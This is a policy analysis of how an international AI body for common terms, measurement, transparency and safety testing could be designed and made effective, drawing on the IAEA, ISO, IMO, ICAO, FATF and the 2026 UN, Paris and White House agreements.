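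Members of the World Health Organization took much longer over their Pandemic Agreement, which requires more of them. They began the process in 2021 and held thirteen rounds of formal negotiation, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025). The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and when members adopted it they still had to negotiate an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the benefits of studying them.

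### Five possible forms

The table compares five forms for a body that would carry out only the four functions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Form | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Handling of secrets | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body under a UN framework convention | Slow to create and usually slow to decide | High | Depends on whom states send | Poor | Medium | Terms; duties to report |
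| Autonomous agency linked to the UN, like the IAEA | Slow to create, then fairly quick | High | High, with its own scientists | Good | High | Testing expectations; incident reports |
| Informal standard-setter with a secretariat, like the Basel Committee | Quick to create, slower to agree rules | Low outside its members | High | Good | Low | Testing expectations; reporting templates |
| The Network with a permanent secretariat | Quick | Low outside its members | Highest on testing | Good | Low | Comparable measurement |
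| Private standards organisation, like ISO/IEC | Already exists; about three years per standard | Medium | Mixed | Poor | Low for governments | Terms; criteria for assessors |

States negotiated the UN climate convention in about 15 months, and it took effect in 1994 after 50 had ratified it. Every member can take part in its yearly conference. A similar convention would therefore suit a glossary or a general duty to report incidents, which work best if nearly every country accepts them. But the climate convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few governments can hold up decisions. A conference of nearly 200 states would also be a bad place to discuss the weaknesses of an unreleased model.

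Governments can also sign a treaty without ratifying it. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention legally binds states that ratify it, and its negotiators compromised to reach consensus, according to the research project ENSURED. Magliveras reported in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it.

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in July 1957. It has its own statute and budget but reports to the UN. A board of 35 countries can take most decisions by majority vote, and the statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets. An AI agency of this kind could store unredacted reports and employ scientists to check national institutes' tests. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, much of which pays for inspections.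 An AI agency without inspectors would cost far less, but it would still need secure offices, vetted staff and computing power.

Governments can agree common standards without a treaty, as they do through the Basel Committee. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten economies set it up in 1974, after a German bank failed and left foreign banks unpaid. Its members agree banking standards by consensus, and the standards have no legal force in a country until that country puts them into its own rules. Most of the small secretariat's staff are on loan from members. This form suits a minimum standard for AI safety testing because the same officials would write and apply it.

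An AI version of the Basel Committee would have trouble finding members. The EU's AI Office can give companies orders, but UK AISI and CAISI can't, and many countries have no such office. It would also face complaints about legitimacy. About a dozen countries wrote Basel's first capital standard, and more than 100 eventually adopted it.

The Network could have a permanent secretariat within months, since Britain already coordinates its work. Fifteen staff at a full cost of $200,000 each would require $3 million a year, or $300,000 from each of the ten members. They could maintain the reference test, organise comparisons between laboratories and publish the results. It would be harder for them to administer a minimum testing requirement as well, because the members have narrowed the Network's purpose to measurement.

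ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees, each with an equal vote. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls their joint AI committee the most active and established body in the field. The paper considers it more promising than the ITU, whose critics complain that lax procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals. But the committee can work only on what its members propose. Users also have to pay for most standards, and courts and small companies would need free access to a glossary that laws cite. Drafts pass through dozens of national bodies, so the committee couldn't keep dangerous test questions secret.

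### One central body or several?

States could divide the work, with ISO/IEC keeping the vocabulary and the Network running the tests. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp argued that a central body would have more political weight, spare governments the expense of attending many forums and make policies easier to coordinate. They also warned that it could be slow and hard to reform. Few countries might join if its rules were demanding, so it might have to weaken them to include everyone.

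They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies. That risk is a reason to give a new organisation a narrow first task and a date for reviewing its mandate.

Others have started from what an institution should do. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models:

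- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint international research
- distributing benefits or access

The four functions fall mostly under norms and coordination, while licensing and inspection belong to enforcement. Maas and Villalobos warned that people who model proposals on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much the world has changed. States now tend to adapt existing institutions, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. The Network with a secretariat fits these trends much better than a new agency modelled on the IAEA.

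Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, proposed four institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would develop advanced systems and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would give researchers the computing power and access to models needed for large safety studies.

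The Governance Organisation is the closest to the body discussed here. The UN's Scientific Panel now does much of what Ho and colleagues wanted from the Commission. They expected the Commission to face political pressure and have difficulty studying risks that had not yet appeared. Maas and Villalobos also cited Roberts's objection that the UN's climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. AI has had no comparable preparation, and scientists agree less about its risks.

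The 2024 paper on AI safety institutes concerns who should sit at the table. It compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards:

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
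| The United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The wide membership of the ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

These ratings are also judgements, but using different groups for different texts is a useful idea. A small group with similar values can agree more easily on how much risk to accept, while a vocabulary benefits from wide participation. It is odd to assign interpretability to the widest group, which has the lowest rating for expertise. The paper reports that NIST put interpretability among the topics that need more scientific work before they are standardised.

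Belfield expected an International AI Agency to grow out of the Network in stages. Its members would run the first evaluations, deepen their cooperation and agree on safeguards at AI summits. Later they would monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Common terms, measurement, transparency and safety testing need only the early stages.

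Belfield thought this might take years or decades. The plan also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous, visible data centres, which would let an agency concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield acknowledged that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such data centres unnecessary. A body that compares test results would be less affected, because it examines finished models.

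*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The common objections to an "IAEA for AI" are that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions can, that private companies lead the field, and that countries disagree about the risks. The first two mainly concern inspection, so they are weak objections to an agency that maintains a glossary and a reference test. The objection about speed applies to all five forms.

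One lesson from nuclear history is that countries may distrust founding texts written by a rival. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, according to work that Hatz cites. Other countries could be similarly suspicious of the Network's testing guidance, much of which builds on an American draft, if the Network's members presented it as finished. The members would do better to invite outsiders to help write the next edition.

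### What the United Nations has created so far

The UN considered new AI institutions before the Call for Control. In September 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body of 39 experts made seven recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity*: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an AI standards exchange, a network for building countries' skills, a global fund, a framework for AI data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The standards exchange would have kept a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI, which is close to the first two functions proposed here, common terms and measurement. The experts did not recommend an agency with inspection powers, but thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

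The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives both a narrow mandate:

| | What the mandate allows | What it excludes or omits |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | One yearly report on existing research, with shorter briefs on particular themes; working groups; updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year | Military AI; prescribing policy; any power to test models, demand data or set standards |
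| Global Dialogue | Up to two days of discussion a year, including on safety, human rights and compatible rules; a summary by the co-chairs | Military AI; any power to adopt binding rules |

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, Guterres said the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. An American representative objected that the selection had not been transparent.

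The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

The UN dialogue produced a summary but no institution, standard or timetable. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it; gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits; human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout an AI system's life; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Almost any government could accept these points, so agreement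 on them does little to show which shared rules might be possible.

The legal scholars found that delegations disagreed even about the basis for a discussion. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars thought access to AI was the subject most likely to lead to commitments.

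The Panel presented its first report at the same meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. This may help the Panel keep the trust of governments that disagree, but someone else must then turn its findings into a standard.

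In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposed linking the Panel to the Network. Finlay runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and helped lead the Geneva session on safety. The link makes sense because the Network can run tests but has few members, while the Panel has worldwide membership but no laboratory. The Panel could assess whether a test method was scientifically sound, but telling countries to adopt it would exceed the Panel's mandate.

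The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which would go further than the Geneva summary. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews them in the session that opens in September 2027. Guterres's deadline for a multilateral framework falls in the same session, so member states could also consider wider mandates or a new body. They would have to find money, because the Panel and the Dialogue now depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

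### How can rules keep up with AI?

ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard. A member proposes the subject, a working group drafts the text, and the committee comments on it. National bodies then vote on a draft over about 12 weeks, and sometimes on a final draft over another eight weeks. ISO reviews the published standard every five years, though a committee can begin a revision earlier. If the computing power used to train frontier AI models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 64-fold in the three years it takes to develop a standard.

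Slow standards can delay laws too. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards to support the AI Act, and expected them in 2025. Tanner and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the standards committee had just approved its first standard. By then the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

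The International Maritime Organization (IMO) had a similar problem with ship safety rules. Amendments to a 1960 convention took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had formally accepted them. Members adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none had entered into force by 1974.

In a new convention that year, the members agreed to treat silence as acceptance of a change instead of refusal, a rule called *tacit acceptance*. They can now adopt a change to most of the technical annexes by a two-thirds vote and set a date for its acceptance, at least a year ahead. The change takes effect six months after that date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. A country that objects in time isn't bound by the change. After the attacks of September 2001, governments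 used this procedure to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002 and bring it into force in July 2004.

An AI body could use the same method on a shorter timetable. Its founding text would contain the mandate and the members' main duties, and states would change it only by a formal amendment. Definitions, reporting fields and tests would go into numbered annexes. Suppose that 40 of the 200 tasks in the third edition of a hacking test have leaked, and the body has 30 members:

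| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat proposes a fourth edition with 40 new tasks |
| 1–40 | Members and outside experts comment; three laboratories try out the new tasks |
| 45 | Members adopt the edition, with at least 20 of 30 votes |
| 45–105 | Members may object; 11 objections would stop it |
| 120 | The fourth edition takes effect and the third expires |
| 485 | The fourth edition expires unless members renew it |

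The ten members that lost the vote would need one more to block the new edition. A member that objected could keep using the third edition, but other countries would have no reason to accept its results. The body shouldn't copy the IMO's tonnage rule, because if computing power replaced tonnage, the United States could block any annex alone. Tanner and colleagues reported the Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

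Expiry dates also create a risk that national laws will refer to a test that no longer exists, if members can't agree on a replacement in time. The annex could allow a single extension of 90 days, during which every result would carry a warning that the test was out of date. Frequent changes are also hard for industry and governments to follow, which is why the IMO's members later agreed to bring most changes to the safety convention into force only once every four years. Four years is too long for an AI test, but a reporting template could change on one fixed date a year.

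Voting rules also have to work when few states have joined. WAICO's agreement requires two-thirds of all members to attend Council meetings. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that WAICO has 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. If all 38 joined and the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough, less than half the membership. With only three members, two could hold a valid meeting. Magliveras warned that this would turn the organisation into a bilateral arrangement. A new AI body could avoid both problems by requiring at least 15 ratifications and counting votes as a share of all members.

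A quick procedure can also entrench a bad method. If officials adopt a test before scientists know what it measures, developers may train their models to pass it, and governments may rely on scores that mean little. NIST's plan for AI standards listed terminology, testing practices and incident response among the subjects ready for standards. But the questions the Network's members left open in February 2026 suggest that some methods are still too new to standardize.

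The body could first publish new tests as trial editions. A trial edition would become a full one after, say, five laboratories had obtained consistent results in two rounds and someone had compared those results with the model's behaviour in real use. ISO does something similar with its publicly available specifications, which it can produce faster than full standards and which last for at most six years. A legislature could still write a trial edition into law without waiting for the full one, so the body should state on the first page which uses the trial edition isn't ready for.

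### Keeping companies from writing their own rules

Developers know more than anyone about frontier models, so a body that excluded them would probably write poor tests. But they also benefit from easy tests. Companies already have seats in some international bodies. In July 2026 the ITU's secretary-general helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, according to Tanner and colleagues. Company membership is less worrying in a commission whose priority is to help people who are still offline than it would be in a committee that sets capability thresholds.

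Chinese companies also take part in policy work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The report, written for the World Internet Conference, proposes a framework centred on the UN.

A reasonable rule would let companies submit evidence and comment on drafts but give votes only to governments. The secretariat would publish each company's comments and explain any change it made in response. Experts would disclose their interests before and during their service, as members of the UN Panel must. Large developers could pay a fixed fee set by a public formula. WAICO can accept donations from companies if its Council approves and the donations don't distort its purposes, but a secretariat hoping for another donation may avoid offending the donor.

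Under these rules, companies would still have influence through their own governments, which may want to protect a successful national industry. Strict limits on conflicts of interest would also shrink a small pool of experts, since many people who understand frontier testing have worked for a developer or taken its money. The body could let such people advise on a test but ask someone without those ties to lead the group.

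### Giving poorer countries a real part

Before the Geneva meeting, governments and others sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that offers only tests of models made in a few rich countries may therefore have little appeal for many of the states whose support it needs.

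WAICO's priority is capacity building. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes plans for staff training, joint research and a service that matches countries' needs with suppliers. SESEC also asked whether WAICO's open structure would lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards. Countries that join a Western-led body without the means to check its tests would face the same problem.

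*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026) calls for a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. It would pay for poorly funded governments, researchers and civil society groups to attend. Membership fees could also depend on income. WAICO plans to base its fees on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the least developed countries.

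Travel money gets officials to meetings, but it doesn't provide staff at home to read drafts. This matters especially under tacit acceptance, because a small ministry that misses a 60-day deadline is treated as having agreed to the change. The fund should therefore pay some officials' salaries for several years and place them in testing institutes. AI companies might still hire the best of them, and donors could stop paying. Members could reduce the reliance on donors by covering the fund from the regular budget, though rich members would then have to accept higher fees.

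### Avoiding another layer of meetings

Small governments already struggle to follow international work on AI. On 7 July 2026, the UN Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society were all under way in Geneva. Ten days later, China opened an AI conference in Shanghai. A country with two AI specialists could not have followed all four events, and another organisation would make the problem worse.

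The body's mandate could require it to adopt an existing text wherever one is good enough, and to explain publicly why it needs any new one. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora proposed building a common safety baseline this way from the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and existing technical standards. Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion in which one participant thought the UN could best serve by coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks.

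The OECD, ISO and the ITU answer to their own members, however, and none of them would have to follow the new body's directions. If ISO/IEC needed three years to correct a definition, the new body would have to wait or write its own version, which would bring back the duplication. It could publish a definition with an expiry date and propose the same text to ISO/IEC, but it could not make ISO/IEC accept it.

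## Why would countries and companies follow rules the body cannot enforce?

ISO can't make anyone follow its standards, yet manufacturers all over the world do. The pressure comes from people with more power over manufacturers than ISO has, such as legislators, large customers, insurers and judges. An AI body that carried out only the four functions would need the same kind of outside pressure to get its rules followed.

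### National law

EU legislators set general safety requirements for a product, and European standards bodies work out the technical details in *harmonised standards*. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a *presumption of conformity*. Authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary. The standards are voluntary, but a toymaker who departs from the toy standards has to pay an approved laboratory to examine the toy.

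The AI Act extends this method to general-purpose models. Until a harmonised standard for them exists, companies can rely on the code of practice to show that they comply. A company that follows neither the code nor a standard must show another adequate way of complying. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European standards bodies often adopt ISO and IEC texts. If they adopted an international test method that ISO/IEC had published, it could become part of this system, though the Commission could still decline to list it.

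This legal effect can change how researchers classify a voluntary text. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out voluntary industry commitments because the organisations behind them have no mandate to govern, but it makes an exception based on the presumption of conformity.

California's SB 53 is looser. It requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, but it doesn't require them to adopt any. They must follow the framework they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company wrote that it would run the fourth edition of an international hacking test before every release, it would have to do so until it published a changed framework with its reasons, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less.

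### Trade law

Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their product regulations on relevant international standards. They can depart from a standard only if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose.

Peru used this article against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. A voluntary international food standard let sellers of other species use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU should have based its rule on that standard, and the EU changed the rule the following year.

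Under WTO rules, a standard counts as international only if it comes from a sufficiently open body. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that an organisation did not qualify because new members could join only by invitation. The Network's guidance would probably fail that test, but a text from a body open to every WTO member might pass.

There are three reasons not to expect much from this route. Article 2.4 doesn't oblige any country to regulate. It also covers goods, and a chatbot used over the internet is probably a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are weaker. Governments have never settled whether a downloaded file is a good or a service. Finally, the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing.

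Trade law could work against safety. If a country required a stricter test than the international one, another government could challenge the requirement, though the challenger would have to show that the international test was good enough for the first country's purpose.

### Audits and published scores

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for 193 countries but can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a country that doesn't follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the others. An AI body could easily adopt the same rule. A country that chose not to require tests for loss of control would file a brief notice, and other countries would then know that its developers might not have run them.

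Many governments have filed such notices late or never. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well countries oversee aviation, and it publishes a percentage score for each country in eight areas, including licensing and accident investigation. ICAO separately flags any "significant safety concern", because an average can hide a dangerous gap.

In Thailand, for example, ICAO's auditors found serious problems in early 2015 with how officials certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published a red flag that June. Thailand had to recertify its international airlines before ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The airlines lost business because other governments acted on ICAO's finding. Those governments had a legal basis for caution, since the convention obliges countries to recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates only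 if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

An AI audit would check whether a national institute has trained testers and a secure laboratory, gets models in time to test them, and repeats a sample of its results. A bad score would matter only if other countries could withhold something in response, such as recognition of that institute's tests.

### Peer review and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes recommendations against money laundering. Experts from other countries review each member's laws and how well officials apply them. Countries with serious weaknesses agree to a plan to correct them and stay on a public "grey list" until they have done so. Many banks check transactions with these countries more closely or avoid dealing with them, even though the FATF doesn't tell banks to stop.

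Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Their International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, covered 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. This is a very large effect, and it is hard to separate from the effect of the weak institutions that got a country listed. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used bank payment records and found a more modest effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

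The grey list has mostly contained smaller and poorer countries. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules for identifying who really owns a company, but the FATF has never put the country on the list. This would be a serious weakness in a similar list for AI, because most frontier developers are in powerful countries that might also be left off.

The Basel Committee publishes bad grades even for its strongest members. Since 2012 its reviewers have compared each member's banking rules with the agreed standards, and some members, including China and Switzerland, amended their rules in response. In 2014 the reviewers rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One reason was an exemption for certain derivatives trades with non-financial companies, and the EU kept that exemption for years afterwards. Peer review seems to work well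 on oversights but much less well on governments' deliberate choices.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

A large customer can make a voluntary standard compulsory for its suppliers. Private companies don't generally have to follow the US government's security standards for computer systems, but a cloud company usually has to meet them to sell to federal agencies, under a programme called FedRAMP. Health services or banks could likewise refuse to buy a model without a completed international test report. They would have less influence over a model that a company uses only internally.

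Insurers benefit from safety standards because they pay for accidents. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the electrical testing laboratory that became UL. An AI insurer could offer a lower premium to a developer that met the testing minimum. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for AI. They may refuse cover instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard policy wording for excluding claims arising from generative AI.

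*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides whether a developer took reasonable care, and American courts often accept voluntary standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

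Following common practice isn't a complete defence, however. In a 1932 American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboat owners were held liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few other tugs had them either. A company that met a weak international minimum could likewise still be held liable. According to the text from the Government of the Netherlands, the governments that signed the Paris Declaration recognised that laws need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. Until laws do so, a victim in one country may struggle to sue a developer in another.

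### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to press countries to meet common standards. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met a common minimum. Each country would license and supervise its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries, and a country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified.

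This design borrows from ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization. The international body doesn't have to inspect every developer, and even governments that don't care much about the risks have a reason to regulate, because otherwise their companies lose customers.

The import ban assumes that members can tell where an AI product came from and keep it out. How well this holds depends on the form in which people receive it:

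| Form | Can a country trace the origin? | Can it cut off the supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Service over the internet | Usually, through the company, its hosts and its payments | Mostly, by giving orders to app stores, payment firms and cloud companies |
| Downloadable weights | At first; less easily after others retrain and rename the model | Barely, since copies remain on users' computers |
| Goods designed or made with AI | Seldom, because the goods may look the same | Yes, at customs, if officials know which goods to stop |

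The case of the Chinese company DeepSeek in Italy illustrates the first two rows. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone in Italy could still download a copy from another site and run it.

The proposal also assumes that being excluded is worse than complying. A company that sells subscriptions would lose revenue if members blocked it. A company that gives its weights away has less to lose, so the threat of exclusion is weakest for the models that are hardest to block. A certified country could partly address this by forbidding its own cloud companies to host uncertified models for customers, though private users would still have their copies.

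Restricting chips looks more practical, because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. Belfield proposed a similar agreement under which only countries with a certified system of regulation could import advanced chips. It would begin with a unique identity number for each chip and a registry of owners, followed by random audits. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A chip ban would slow the training of new frontier models in an uncertified country, but it would do much less to limit the use of models whose weights are already public, because people can run them on older or fewer chips.

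Import bans could also break WTO rules. The United States certified countries in a similar way under a 1989 law that barred shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets didn't protect sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that American officials had applied the law unfairly, partly because they expected other countries to copy the American programme. In 2001 it accepted revised American rules that allowed different programmes if they were comparably effective. An AI organisation's decisions would be easier to defend legally if it judged whether each country's rules worked and didn't require every country to have the same ones.

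The American officials also admitted some shipments from uncertified countries if the boats had used nets that let turtles escape. A similar exception would be fair to a careful AI developer with a careless government, but it would also reduce the pressure on that government to regulate.

Hatz reports that critics also object on political grounds, arguing that clubs of advanced countries that restrict inputs can deepen global inequality, as they say the nuclear regime has. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also describes, is meant to address this by combining restrictions with a promise to share the benefits of AI widely. Countries that can't afford a regulator would also need help with certification, or they would lose access to chips because they are poor.

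### The Paris Declaration and the White House accord

Neither of the main agreements of autumn 2026 includes penalties like these. Six American companies signed the White House accord six weeks before the Paris meeting.

| | Paris Declaration (November) | White House accord (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list | President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
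| Main promises | Common evaluation methods, published findings, shared incident warnings, means of shutdown | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | National authorities and independent evaluators, without naming any | The company's own team, the auditor it hires and its board committee |
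| After a breach | No stated consequence | No stated penalty; the board committee should make sure problems are fixed |

The accord originally had no dates either. On 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines with a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The companies only "will aim" to hold the board review by 31 January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

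Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But the signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much trust in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents.

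The accord is more specific than the Paris text about how a company should organise its checks, and anyone can find out in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company with modest controls could pass its audit, and six auditors might apply six different standards. Mascellino reported that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could adopt an international testing minimum as their common standard if one existed. Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies to sign both texts, could then use one report for both.

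### Does the Paris text lack teeth?

CeSIA, the French think tank whose complaint about the Paris text Stanciuc reported, works on preventing major risks from AI. It had objected to voluntary promises before. In its newsletter, it summed up the New Delhi AI summit, which drew delegations from more than 80 countries, as *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). The seven chakras were the themes of the final declaration.

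CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* gives an example of what can happen to a promise without a penalty. Anthropic dropped what CeSIA called its flagship commitment, a pledge never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safety measures were sufficient. A signature on a diplomatic text is an even weaker guarantee than a company's own flagship promise.

Enforcement often comes later, and from someone other than the body that wrote the rules. The FATF published its recommendations a decade before it began naming uncooperative countries, and banks did much of the enforcing. Californian law would require a developer to keep its Paris promises if it copied them into its safety framework. Regulators can also treat a broken public promise as deception. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order that had settled earlier charges about its privacy promises. Britain also wants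 to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

CeSIA is right about the current text. The reply depends on steps nobody has promised to take, and on wording precise enough for a regulator or a court to use. The developers' promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" would be almost impossible to enforce. A commitment to "give an independent evaluator 20 working days with the model before release" would be easy to check, and a legislature could copy it into law. The standing body could improve the declaration most by drafting commitments that specific.

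### What an outsider could check

Someone must be able to check whether a company kept even a precise promise. The body or a national institute could use documents, tests and the developer's cooperation to check some claims well, but could hardly check others at all.

| Claim | Evidence | Are inspection powers necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| The company published its framework and model report | The documents | No |
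| It hired an independent auditor | The auditor's confirmation, contract and other business with the company | No |
| The model is below a capability threshold | Tests on a version without safeguards | No, if the developer gives access |
| The safeguards resist attack | Attempts by specialists to defeat them | No, but failure to break them isn't proof |
| The company can shut a model down quickly | A drill that evaluators watch | No, for the systems it shows them |
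| The model on sale is the one that evaluators tested | Matching files for open weights; company records for a hosted model | Partly |
| Staff monitor every internal agent | Logs and access to the monitoring system | Yes, to be sure that no agents are missing |
| The company isn't training a larger model in secret | Chip registry, data centre records and site visits | Yes |

The last two claims are hard to check because they are about everything a company does. A tester can examine the model it receives, but testing that model can't show that another one doesn't exist. Someone would have to count the company's chips and compare their use with what the company reported.

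Belfield describes one technical method that Shavit proposed in 2023 for detecting unreported training runs. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with such a run. The auditor doesn't learn what the chip is calculating. A government would still need legal authority to require these checks, and inspectors would have to make sure that the registry included every chip and that nobody had tampered with the chips.

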